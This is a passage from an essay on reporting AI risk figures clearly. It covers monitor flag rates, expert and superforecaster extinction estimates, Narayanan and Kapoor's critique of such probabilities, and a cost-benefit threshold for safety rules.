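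This takes three sentences instead of one phrase, but readers can now judge how common the flags were. They would still need to know how often customers encounter such behaviour, how many tasks customers run, how many flags were correct, and how much misbehaviour the monitor missed with each model.

The rewritten claim doesn't cover repeated use either. A programmer who gave the assistant 20 tasks on each of 250 working days would run 5,000 tasks a year. At the simulation's rates, those tasks would produce about three flags with Astra and seven with Sol. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be 96% with Astra and 99.9% with Sol, which makes the improvement look trivial. The expected number is therefore more informative for accidents that can happen many times. The chance of at least one success is better suited to attacks, where a single success may be enough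 for the attacker.

OpenAI's claim that it cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80% can't be restated in absolute terms, because the company hasn't published the failure rate in ordinary use.

The extinction estimate comes from the 2022 tournament, and people often shorten it to "AI experts see a 3% chance of extinction". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the spread of the answers, which makes a fuller version possible:

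> In forecasts last updated in October 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%, and about three quarters of them answered 1% or less. These figures are personal judgments.

The new version shows that the experts disagreed among themselves as well as with the superforecasters. An expert at the upper end of the middle half gave a probability 48 times as high as an expert at the lower end did. A reader who sees only "3%" might assume that most experts gave a similar figure.

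Readers still can't tell what regulation the forecasters expected, or how likely they thought it was that someone would build superintelligence. The tournament also didn't check whether its experts would give similar answers if asked to express them as "1 in X". About half the experts dropped out, so the remaining answers may not represent even the people who originally agreed to take part. A good report would give the exact question and the dropout rate in a note, and link to the forecasters' reasons.

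Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10% within the next decade" already includes an outcome and a time period. He could improve it by adding an end date, his best guess or an upper bound, and the safeguards he expects.

### Are extinction estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all, however they are worded. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers use records of past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining counts of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ by orders of magnitude.

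titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would tell us only about current systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that their estimates of very small risks are accurate, because ordinary scores hardly penalise exaggerating those risks. They compare a hypothetical forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

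That conclusion is too strong, because the trillion depends on how they set up the comparison. Most of their questions are about fairly likely events, where the two forecasters agree, and the different question sets add a lot of noise. Suppose someone instead gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. That person should expect about ten to happen, but almost certainly none will. A test of unlikely events can therefore identify someone who habitually exaggerates small risks.

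Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that such a test still wouldn't show that a forecaster is right about AI, because skill at predicting rare accidents may not extend to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

The main reply to them is that governments can't avoid betting on the size of the risk. Rejecting a safety rule is also a decision, and whether it is a good one depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Let *p* be the risk of extinction, *k* the share of it that a rule would remove, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the rule. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worthwhile if

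*p* × *k* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*k* × *L*).

Suppose the rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, at $1 million each, the loss would be $8 quadrillion, and the rule would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk is lower than that, unless it doubts the rule would work or has other objections.

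This reply shows that a bet is unavoidable, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable. Their unreliability hardly matters for the $10 billion rule, since the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 300 times the break-even risk. If the rule cost $10 trillion, the break-even risk would be 1.25%, and the rule would be justified on the experts' median of 3% but not on the superforecasters' median. The choice of estimate therefore matters most for expensive policies, such as a long halt to AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies most strongly to them. The assumption that the rule removes a tenth of the risk is also a guess, and doubling or halving that fraction would change the result just as much as doubling or halving *p*.

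Narayanan and Kapoor also object to calculations of this kind because an enormous loss can make almost any precaution seem worthwhile, as in Pascal's wager about believing in God. They would choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That is a good way to select the first few policies, but it doesn't help with deciding on measures that are justified only if the risk is substantial. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk. As another commenter on their essay pointed out, it is hard to be confident of this while saying that the risk is too uncertain to estimate.

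Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument concerns legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and "forecasters said 3%" isn't one. But a government could meet this demand by explaining the reasons behind a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends assigning probabilities to such events. According to the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, probabilities complement scenario planning and let people check who predicts AI progress accurately. The second benefit applies to nearer-term questions, such as when AI will pass a certain test, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind.

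A forecast of extinction can reasonably inform policy as one stated assumption among several. An official should check whether the decision would change if the probability of extinction were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. If it wouldn't, the official can decide without first settling the disagreement between forecasters. If it would, the government has to defend its choice of estimate publicly.

### Neutrality, overload and weaker warnings

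A reporting standard can be useful even if it isn't neutral, and critics are right that no format is, as the experiment with survival and mortality rates showed. If a company must report the same measure for every model, it can't switch between percentage points and relative reductions depending on which looks better. Researchers who follow CONSORT also report where they registered their trial and which outcomes they added later. AI companies could likewise announce their main measures of safety before testing a model, so that readers would know they hadn't picked the most flattering result afterwards.

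Printing several formats could also overload readers. Medical researchers evidently take this problem seriously, since GRADE limits its tables to seven outcomes. But the FDA's model sentence for a television advertisement includes two rates and a relative reduction, so a release post has room for them too. In Perneger and Agoritsas's experiment, patients who saw several formats responded much like those who saw mortality rates alone, which suggests that the extra figures didn't confuse them badly. The main claim should give both rates and one or two measures of the difference. The intervals, results over repeated attempts and exact questions can go in a table below it.

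The objection that careful wording weakens warnings is harder to dismiss. Hubinger's short sentence reached millions of people, and a version with an end date and a list of assumptions might not have. No experiment has measured how much such details weaken an AI warning. But reporters dropped "more than" from his figure and added a condition he hadn't stated, and a fuller original would have made both mistakes less likely.

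A warning also doesn't have to include a number. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, but they praise it as "admirably blunt" and prefer it to what they regard as false precision. They note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Someone who mainly wants to raise the alarm can describe the danger in words and explain the reasons for it. Anyone who adds a probability should at least say what outcome it covers, by what date, and that it is a personal judgment, as in "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036."
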